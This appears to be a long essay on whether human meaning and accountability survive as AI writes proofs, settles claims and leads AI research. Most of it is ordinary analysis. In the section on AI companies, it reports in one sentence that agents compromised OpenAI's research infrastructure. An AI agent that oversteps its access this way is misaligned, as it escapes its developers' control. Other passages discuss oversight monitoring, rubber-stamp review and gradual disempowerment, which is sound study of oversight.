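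People use the word "meaning" for at least three things. One is the interpretation of a result. If refusals rise by a fifth in a year, somebody has to work out whether claimants are healthier, the rules are stricter or officers have stopped checking. Another is a purpose that makes the work worth doing, such as keeping ill people out of poverty. A third is the value of work in the worker's own life. An officer may find this value in getting a frightened man his money, and lose it if she spends her day signing letters.

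AI already writes interpretations, and it can propose purposes and argue well for each. It can't feel the officer's satisfaction for her, though it can take over the part of her job that gave her any. If its interpretation is right and its proposed purpose is good, it is hard to say what a person still adds. Philosophers have variously suggested that someone has to care about the work, be committed to what they say about it, or endorse its purpose.

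### Caring, committing and endorsing

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. On this view, things have meaning only to someone to whom things matter. A system can list the reasons for keeping ill people out of poverty, but it doesn't care whether they go hungry. Susan Wolf's 2010 account of meaning in life also requires someone who cares, since she holds that a life is meaningful when a person loves things worth loving and acts on that love.

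This argument seems right about the value of work in the worker's own life, but it gives little reason to keep a human role in decisions. The warehouse worker cares more than anyone about what his refusal means, but he has no part in the decision. The purpose of the benefit would still matter to thousands of people if the agency let an AI settle it. The argument also doesn't exclude machines for ever, because things would matter to a future system that had interests of its own.

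Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts from what people do when they make claims. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things isn't claiming that they are red, because it has no idea what follows from that or what would count against it. For Brandom, a person who makes a claim commits to defending it if challenged and accepting what follows from it, and allows others to rely on it. Other people keep a kind of score of each speaker's commitments.

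Suppose the director declares that the benefit exists to keep ill people out of poverty. A claimant who lost his payments because a hospital posted a scan late can object that the deadline makes ill people poor. The director then has to change the deadline, defend it or take back her declaration. An AI could write the same declaration and answer the same objection, perhaps better. But if it concedes the point, the deadline doesn't change, and its next conversation may begin with no record of the concession.

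Brandom's account therefore explains why stating reasons isn't enough, but it doesn't show that only people can make the commitment that is also needed. Being committed depends partly on whether others treat the speaker as bound, and a community could decide to treat an AI that way if the AI had a lasting record and a bond. People can also make commitments they are in no position to keep, as the officer does when she signs a letter she couldn't defend without rereading it.

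The view that meaning lies in endorsement is less demanding. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is fully a person's own when they want to be moved by it. The same can be said of purposes, no matter who drafted the words. Couples who marry with centuries-old vows, for example, can still mean what they say.

To test this, suppose the director asks an AI what the benefit is for. It suggests that the benefit gives people time to recover without fear of losing their homes. She has never thought of it that way, but it strikes her as exactly right. She repeats it to her staff and means it. An AI having thought of this purpose first can't disqualify it, since most people get their purposes from parents, teachers and books.

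She doesn't know that she would have found it exactly right, too, if the AI had suggested that the benefit exists to help people back into work. So although she sincerely endorses the purpose, she didn't choose it. She is like the analysts in Anthropic's trial who felt that a recommendation was mostly theirs after the agent had made the choices behind it.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that people should also be able to accept how they came to hold a desire. If a colleague shows the director the other suggestion, she may compare the two and still think that recovery matters more, or she may feel that the AI led her to that view and lose confidence in it. Her later decisions are further evidence of whether the purpose is her own. Suppose the AI recommends ending all payments after six months, and she refuses because people with spinal injuries need longer. She is then using the purpose to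 reject a recommendation from the AI that suggested it, and it would be odd to insist that the purpose still belongs to the AI.

Endorsing a purpose can be enough, then, if the person has compared alternatives and the purpose affects later decisions. That standard is demanding for a busy office, and clicking "approve" under a mission statement doesn't meet it.

### The achievement gap

Endorsing a purpose doesn't guarantee that the work has any value in the worker's own life. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", in which something good happens but no person can properly take credit for it. These are the positive counterpart of responsibility gaps. An achievement is roughly a worthwhile result that somebody brings about through their own effort and skill rather than luck. Danaher and Nyholm think achievement is a large part of what makes work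 meaningful.

Before the agency had AI, the officer might have spent an hour on a confusing file and discovered that a man qualified after all. Now the AI finds this in seconds and she approves it. The man gets his money sooner, and she may be glad for him, but she has achieved very little.

Daniel Tigard, who also denies that there are responsibility gaps, replied the same year, agreeing that automation threatens achievement at work and that this calls for a response, but denying that it leaves a gap in responsibility. The comparison with responsibility gaps does fail in one respect. A man who wrongly lost his benefit is owed an answer. The officer has lost something she valued, but nobody is owed praise for something that no person did.

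Another reply is that people can still achieve things at a different level, because directing a hundred AI agents well is difficult. This is true, but if one director and an AI system replace 200 officers, the officers still lose the achievements their work gave them. In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, also pointed out that people who use generative AI can deserve blame for bad output they failed to check, while earning little credit for good output that took them little effort. The same may be true of people whose job is to sign off on an AI system's work.

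In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher suggested that people could look for achievement in games and similar pursuits, where nobody needs the result. Chess players still train for years even though computers beat all of them. Some mathematicians may come to feel that way about proofs, but others took up the subject to find out things that nobody knew.

### How a machine checks a proof

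Mathematicians faced this loss in 2026. An OpenAI model's answer to a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 was announced on 20 May, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Six months later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalised version of that hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for a program called Lean.

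Mathematicians traditionally accepted a proof once enough competent readers had found it convincing. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, can check a proof without convincing anybody. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. De Moura's slides, *Lean*, define a number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, an author has to supply a suitable *k*. Lean accepts 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects 2, which gives 5, however persuasive the accompanying comments are.

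Longer proofs work the same way, with many more steps. Each step has to follow from the rules of logic, a basic assumption or a theorem already proved in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and sceptics can export it and run it through an independent checker. Authors can draw on a shared library, Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. That makes the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis about seven times as long as the library.

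Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. Hales recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Notes from a course at MIT point out that the kernel's verdict, accept or reject, gives AI an unambiguous measure of success. The benefits tribunal has no such measure. Once an AI can write a good letter for a bad decision, the tribunal can learn little from a good letter. Good writing cannot get a false theorem past the kernel, though a software fault might, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that could let a false statement through. People have to find and fix such bugs, which have nothing to do with how convincing a proof is.

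### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, Kevin Buzzard's project to teach mathematicians Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody can prove it.

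The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally requires *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number qualifies, so the statement is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

A reader can also assume that the kernel checked more than it did. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, by Xena's count, some with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it does.

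Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as rigorous mathematics. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column, the company assigned outside experts to each of the main discoveries it announced that day. It wanted them to understand and verify the proofs, explain them to others, check what earlier work the proofs used and decide how to release them.

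The five experts reviewing the Yang–Mills proof started by comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues described on 3 November. Three weeks later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer had settled whether the proof was valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the proof passed them.

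AI already does much of this job. AI systems now write the formal statements as well as the proofs, and a system that can turn a paper into Lean can presumably check that the two match. People may also struggle to do this check. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

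Physicists keep some authority over whether the formal theorem matches what they mean by Yang–Mills theory, even though an AI might judge the match faster and more accurately, because the question is about their own meaning. That authority is weaker when the AI introduces the concept, because people then have no earlier meaning to compare it with.

### Importance, understanding and credit

People also still decide which theorems matter, partly because they posed most of the problems. When OpenAI solved several problems in his field, the computer scientist Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, "I feel their importance in my bones." He had spent a couple of years on one of them as a graduate student. A result can be important in this sense without being useful. A faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, was among the October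 results that most interested Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. The improvement is so tiny that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but it broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

An AI trained on mathematicians' writing could probably predict which results they will find important, and rank open problems accordingly. That ranking would still depend on mathematicians finding things important. But if the mathematicians directing the work mostly choose from problems that an AI suggests, they risk sincerely coming to care about whatever it ranks highly.

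Human understanding has fallen furthest behind. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of its proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the AI's paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked an AI model what one part of the proof achieved, it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. The written proof for Yang–Mills runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

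AI therefore produces the obscure proof and also helps people understand it, but Moshkovitz still has to work to understand it herself. That work can lead to better results. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved the May result on Erdős's problem within weeks.

AI also searches for earlier work and cites it, but it has done this badly in some prominent cases. Moshkovitz found many citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant, and Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't properly credit the research it was built on. A better system could probably credit earlier work more thoroughly than most authors do. But it takes judgement to decide whether a result is a new idea or a small step beyond an earlier paper, and mathematicians' careers depend on the answer, so they are unlikely to accept an AI's judgement without arguing.

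The Unique Games proof also comes close to a pure achievement gap. People built the model and set it to work, but no mathematician found the proof. Aaronson consoles his wife by pointing out that she always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it. Being right is worth something, but it isn't what she spent those years trying to do.

### Making understanding the aim

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use their subject. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration describes the goal of mathematics as human "conceptual understanding and insight". The Chinese report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) gives more of the winners' argument. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because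 a solution usually brought new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, sometimes for decades, until students could learn them. If companies treat solved problems as the goal, they can produce many answers without this process. Students may also lose the exercises that teach them to do research.

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went further, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay central, but he thinks the complaint is untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that the objectors haven't explained why holding back would benefit the public instead of mathematicians' careers.

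Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that what counts as understanding has changed before. Human mathematicians produced the original proof about finite simple groups over several decades and thousands of pages, and no individual could fully absorb it. An AI's proof may also take a community to understand. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects one person to grasp everything, but it is less reassuring about 722 papers at once, because a community would also need time to understand them.

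Some mathematicians want something else from their subject. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science and civilisation. Machine-checked proofs serve that purpose very well, whether or not anyone understands them. This disagreement is about what mathematics is for, so Lean can't settle it. Mathematicians can ask an AI for the best case on each side, but somebody then has to choose, and the choice will affect whom universities and funders train.

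Two proposals apply the idea beyond mathematics. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks what would be left to learn if AI carried out every task perfectly once someone had specified it. Yao's answer, "post-instrumental learning", consists of five capacities:

- setting and revising goals
- giving reasons that others can test
- challenging decisions
- refusing to rely on a system, and rebuilding the practice without it
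- taking part in the shared work through which people learn judgement

Yao calls it "capacity dissolution" when these capacities fade while the output keeps improving. For example, a public agency may send an applicant a clear and correct decision even though nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. This differs from ordinary loss of skill, because the agency may still employ excellent specialists and offer a formal appeal.

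The argument shows that better AI doesn't automatically make learning pointless, but not that people will keep setting the goals, because Yao assumes from the start that the perfect AI has no rightful authority over them. An agency could still let a system set its goals, even though that would go beyond mere execution.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering*, by Liming Zhu, Qinghua Lu and Ming Ding of the Australian research agency CSIRO, turns the same concern into a design requirement. They want developers to specify who should understand what, and why, even where human understanding wouldn't improve the result. People need understanding to work out what they want, to act well and to govern themselves together, and they may also be curious. An AI's grasp of a subject doesn't give a person any of this, so people still have reason to understand the subject even if they can no longer improve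 on the AI's work.

One of their design patterns, "branch and compare goals", would have people explore alternative goals, which the director in the example never did. But they have tried their approach only on two imagined cases, and they acknowledge that an assessor may mistake rehearsed answers for understanding. They suggest that funders or employers could pay people to make AI's discoveries comprehensible, but they don't predict that anyone will.

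## Will economic pressure leave the steering to people?

Whether employers will pay people to understand, direct or check AI's work depends largely on what they gain from doing so. One economic argument is that this gain will grow as AI improves, because cheap machine work makes good human decisions worth more. The opposing argument is that people are slow, so a firm that waits for them loses business to one that doesn't.

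### Why employers might keep people

In 2019 the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguished prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in a missing fact, such as whether a claimant could manage seated work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises their idea of judgement, which involves knowing what to want and what counts as success. When AI lowers the cost of prediction, judgement can become more valuable because it affects more cases.

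Suppose a benefits agency's best forecast gives every claimant a 60% chance of being fit for work. If the agency thinks wrongly refusing a disabled person is twice as bad as wrongly paying a fit one, it should refuse only people who are more than 67% likely to be fit. If it thinks wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. With such a crude forecast, the choice of ratio doesn't matter, because the agency pays everybody either way. But suppose an AI system puts the chance at 5% for some claimants, 75% for others and 95% for the rest. Those at 75% lose the benefit if wrongful refusal is judged twice as bad and keep it if it is judged four times as bad, so somebody should think hard about the ratio.

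That thinking is steering, and better predictions have made it matter more. But the agency only has to do it once, and the system can then apply the ratio to every claim. Judgement may therefore become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also concluded that cheaper prediction lowers the value of judgement in some tasks. In a 2025 model by David Autor and Neil Thompson, the result depends on which tasks AI takes over. The officer's remaining work needs more expertise if AI takes over her filing, but less if it takes over interpreting scans, in which case the agency can hire somebody cheaper.

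A separate argument is that badly supervised AI loses money. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the risks to deter them. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber, whose test car killed the pedestrian in Arizona, had to sell its self-driving unit.

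The example supports their argument less than it seems to. Crashes are public, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence, not through market pressure alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which firms competed by cutting safety because other people suffered the harm. They think such races end once regulation makes firms pay for that harm. Until then, a benefits agency faces no market pressure to avoid wrongful refusals, and it saves money when one goes unchallenged.

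### What an hour of review is worth

Even an organisation that pays for its own mistakes may stop looking for them. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle travel claims. All the figures here are invented. A reviewer costs £60 an hour, checks 12 claims in that time and catches 60% of the errors. Each error that gets through costs the insurer £500. Then

value of an hour's review = claims checked × error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error.

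If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, an hour's review saves £180 (12 × 0.05 × 0.6 × £500), which is three times its cost. The break-even error rate is about 1.7%, below which the insurer saves money by not checking.

| Invented case | Error rate | Loss per error | Saved by an hour's review | Worth £60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 5% | £500 | £180 | Yes |
| Better system | 1% | £500 | £36 | No |
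| Better system, larger claims | 1% | £5,000 | £360 | Yes |
| Much better system, larger claims | 0.1% | £5,000 | £36 | No |

Greater output can leave more customers with wrong decisions even as the AI improves. For example, an insurer might handle 1,000 claims a week, of which the AI gets 50 wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of those errors, so 20 reach customers. A better AI then lets the insurer handle 20,000 claims a week, and gets 200 wrong. Checking every claim would cost £100,000 and prevent errors worth £60,000, so the insurer stops checking and all 200 errors reach customers.

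Reviewers also introduce mistakes. If they wrongly change one correct decision in 100, and each mistake costs £500, an hour spent checking the better system adds about £59 of errors and removes £36. Review would then lose money even if the reviewers were unpaid.

A sensible insurer would check selectively. Suppose a second AI picks out the 1,000 riskiest claims, which contain half the errors. Reviewing them costs £5,000 and prevents £30,000 in losses. This resembles the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to approving every action, and it needs as many hours of review as the insurer paid for at the start. But an AI now selects which claims people review, and nobody checks the claims that contain the other 100 errors.

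The delay from human review can matter more than the reviewer's wages. If review takes a fifth of a job's time and AI makes the rest instant, the job can get at most five times faster, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. A competitor that drops review has no such limit, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expected a person who approves every action either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe rival.

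Where the law or customers expect a signature, rubber-stamping is probably the more likely result. An insurer that cuts review from five minutes to 20 seconds per claim lowers the cost of each review from £5 to about 33p, and can still say that a person approved every claim.

These calculations don't include the value of choosing between defensible options, because neither option is an error. A firm will pay a person to make that choice only if its owners care which option the firm takes and think the person will choose better than the AI.

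### Does judgement move or disappear?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that human judgement moves to different tasks. AI has passed human experts on many well-defined tasks with checkable answers, but it remains weaker at others. The paper therefore recommends that people concentrate on specifying work, handling exceptions and verifying results, and that organisations automate the rest openly.

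The main evidence that economic pressure may not leave the steering to people is a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When the person was the stronger partner, adding AI improved the person's result by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, adding the person lowered the AI's result by 0.54 standard deviations. In a separate medical study, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most of the 106 experiments predate today's models and their results varied widely, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. An employer who acted on that pattern would keep people only where they are still stronger than the AI.

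People disagree about how many such places remain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real tasks are like chess. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists reliability on long tasks among the lasting human advantages, partly on the basis of tests from 2024 and 2025. That evidence quickly became dated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take people 12 hours, whereas a model from two years earlier managed tasks that take four minutes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* itself warns that several of the gaps it describes narrowed or closed while it was being written. People can keep moving to work that AI does badly, but they may have to move again before they finish retraining.

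The paper also divides "judgement" into setting preferences and verifying output. It predicts that people will get worse at verification without practice, but argues that relying on AI won't obviously erode their ability to set preferences. Anthropic's farming trial gives reason to doubt the second claim, because the analysts let the agent make most of their analytical choices even though they hadn't lost any skill.

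Most workplaces had changed little when researchers collected the paper's data. Among 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces, chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours two years after adoption began. AI companies have handed much more of their own work to AI and have started to publish figures on it.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish them regularly.

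IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. In the work it leads, Claude does most of the task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and internal messages, and had Claude investigate how much of each kind of task AI was doing. A separate Claude model then graded the level of automation.

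The estimate thus depends heavily on AI systems grading the role of AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which interpretation is right.

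OpenAI's figures show how uneven the delegation is. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results behind that average varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

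A success rate on assigned tasks measures execution, since somebody had already chosen the tasks. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), addressed steering more directly. It says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced.

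The interventions are reasonable evidence that people were still directing longer tasks, although an intervention could be anything from a change of aim to a reminder. The share of text is much weaker evidence, because important decisions can take very few words. The agent in the farming trial could argue for yield per hectare in a sentence and then write pages of code to calculate it. If its influence were measured by word count, nearly all of it would look like coding.

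Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some of the steering. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better step. It picked the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so the results don't show that Claude steers better overall, but they do suggest that researchers who ask Claude what to do next will have good reason to follow its answer more often.

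In another project, Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, compared with 23% for two researchers who had worked on it for about a week, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had a real role in choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, but that role ended before most of the work began.

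Anthropic's oversight figures look like the insurer's selective review on a much larger scale. IT之家 reports that automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That may be enough if the system ranks the transcripts well, but we can't tell that from the number of reviews.

People still make some large decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted those models again, and the computing power used for their training experiments fell by 59% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Managers had decided where the work could happen, but most of it continued because of the pressure to use expensive machines.

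Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, the same weekend that the company described how fast it was moving. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a coordinated slowdown. If these leaders want other companies to slow down with them, they probably feel that competition limits what they can decide alone.

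These figures don't show whether the people who set priorities compared alternatives or just accepted what an agent proposed. To find out, a company would have to vary its agents' recommendations at random, as the farming trial did. An employee may nominally set every goal and still lose track of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

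AI companies are also unusual employers, because they sell these systems and their staff know them well. But other people delegate important work too. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people handing over consequential tasks.

### When institutions stop needing people

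In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the economic argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers with money to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all withhold their cooperation. If AI can replace these contributions, institutions lose some of their reasons to respond to people, even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction.

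Each step towards this could be sensible. An agency replaces 200 benefits officers with an AI system because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Those officers could have refused together to apply a rule they thought cruel. A director who instructs only the AI system will never face such a refusal, and neither will the minister who instructs the director.

People would normally rely on the state to correct a harmful economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's ability to do this could weaken too, because changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to wage earners, and rich companies can influence both laws and public opinion. Citizens could keep the formal right to steer through votes and shareholdings, while their choices had less and less effect.

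Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could, at little extra cost, make individual AI systems reliably work as intended. People could then ask their own systems to warn them if they were losing influence, and to bargain or invest on their behalf. This reply is strong for people who own something to bargain with but weaker for the warehouse worker, who might get excellent advice from his AI and still have nothing the agency needs.

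Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change, which is a different reason for doubt, because voters and lawmakers would have decades to respond. Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which shows that an organisation can adapt much faster when it wants to. But one AI company is a poor guide to how fast hospitals or benefits agencies will change.

Disability benefits also complicate Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Governments already support many people whose labour they don't need, including pensioners and people too ill to work, so economic dependence can't be the only thing that makes institutions respond. But these people live among relatives and neighbours who work, pay taxes and vote, and who may expect to need the same help one day. No country has had to find out whether its government would keep paying such benefits if it no longer needed the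 work of most of its voters.

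## What could keep human accountability real?

Employers who want people to answer for AI's work have to do more than ask them to sign off on it. Researchers have proposed measures ranging from asking reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer to having two AI systems debate in front of them. Most address one particular failure, so a measure that helps a benefits officer catch mistakes may not help with claims where neither approving nor refusing would be a mistake.

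### Deciding before the AI does

The simplest measure against deferring to the AI is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues call "pre-commitment". The officer would read the warehouse worker's file and write down whether she would approve the claim and why before opening the AI's letter, so the letter could not anchor her first judgement. If she then changed her mind, the change would be on record, and a tribunal could ask what had convinced her.

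After the trial with the farming cooperative, Anthropic's researchers suggested asking experts for their view first, according to *Everything but the Software* (2026), an exploratory study of programming with AI agents. That study proposes that people also record the alternatives they considered, but it didn't test the procedure.

The trial gives some reason for doubt, since analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. A written record might make people more reluctant to switch. Even if it didn't, it would let others see how often they switched, which a signed letter doesn't.

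Recording an independent view takes time. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and two minutes to review an AI draft. If she recorded her own view of every claim, she would spend 22 minutes on each, longer than before the agency had AI. If she did it for a random tenth of claims, her average would rise from two minutes to four. Those claims would also give her practice at interpreting scans and give the agency a sample of independent human decisions to compare with the AI's. But she could still defer to the AI on the other nine-tenths.

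Training costs less, but the evidence for it isn't encouraging. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had all spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to judge its advice. They then diagnosed six written cases with an AI available to consult. Half received only accurate suggestions and averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half, for whom the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions, averaged 73.3%. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

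### Hearing the other option

A person can also defer to an AI because no alternative came up. Turner recommends giving an AI assistant standing instructions to state each analytical choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to know how its conclusions would change under those alternatives.

This now takes little effort for statistical work. The farming problem had four analytical choices with two options each, and an agent could run all 16 combinations. If 15 of the 16 estimates cleared the board's threshold, it would hardly matter which options the analyst preferred. If only eight did, the board would learn that its decision depended on what it meant by productivity and which farms it cared about, and it could discuss that openly.

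An AI can leave the verdict to a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. When the assistant labelled an alert uncertain, the analysts generally kept its write-up and made the decision themselves. Of 40 such alerts, they closed 26 as harmless and left only 12 uncertain.

The analysts still relied heavily on the assistant's account of the facts, keeping a median of 94% of the draft even when they deleted its recommendation. The study also did not randomise which alerts the assistant left open, so the analysts may have known more about those cases. The study suggests that people will make a decision if the AI leaves it to them, but not that they will make it independently.

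An AI that presents both sides of a decision also chooses which options to present. If its letter gives the best case for refusing the warehouse worker and for approving him, the officer may not think of paying him for three months and ordering a new scan. Asking her to list the options before she reads the letter would help, though it would take more of her time.

### Measuring deferral at work

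Herdagdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure deferral and to help experts recognise it. Their own method could work in an office. For files that support either outcome, the agency would toss a coin to decide whether the AI's letter argued for approval or refusal. Then

deferral = share approved when the AI favours approval − share approved when the AI favours refusal.

If officers approved 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, deferral would be 50 percentage points. With 200 files in each group, the margin of error would be about eight points, or somewhat more because each officer's decisions tend to be similar. In an office of 50 people, each person would need to review eight files.

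The agency shouldn't do this with live claims, because some people would lose their income on a coin toss. It could instead mix closed or invented files into the ordinary workload and tell staff that it sometimes does so. It would also have to interpret the results carefully, because an officer who refuses everybody has a deferral score of zero, and so does one who ignores both the letter and the file.

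Another test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an employer respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. An agency might insert a false statement about a scan into one letter in every hundred, then withdraw any such letter that an officer approved. The earlier calculation about the insurer assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors, and the insurer could use canaries to measure the true rate. But an officer could catch every false statement and still defer completely on borderline claims, so an agency would need both tests.

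Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for indirect signs of fatigue. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an officer may stop asking for more information in high-stakes cases. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. An officer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it.

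Other measures on their list change the conditions of the job:

- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- The software stops before a consequential action and shows alternatives, so that the user has to choose between them.
- Related actions reach the reviewer as one batch instead of a stream of separate requests.
- Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody reviews output that they would benefit from approving.
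- Employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

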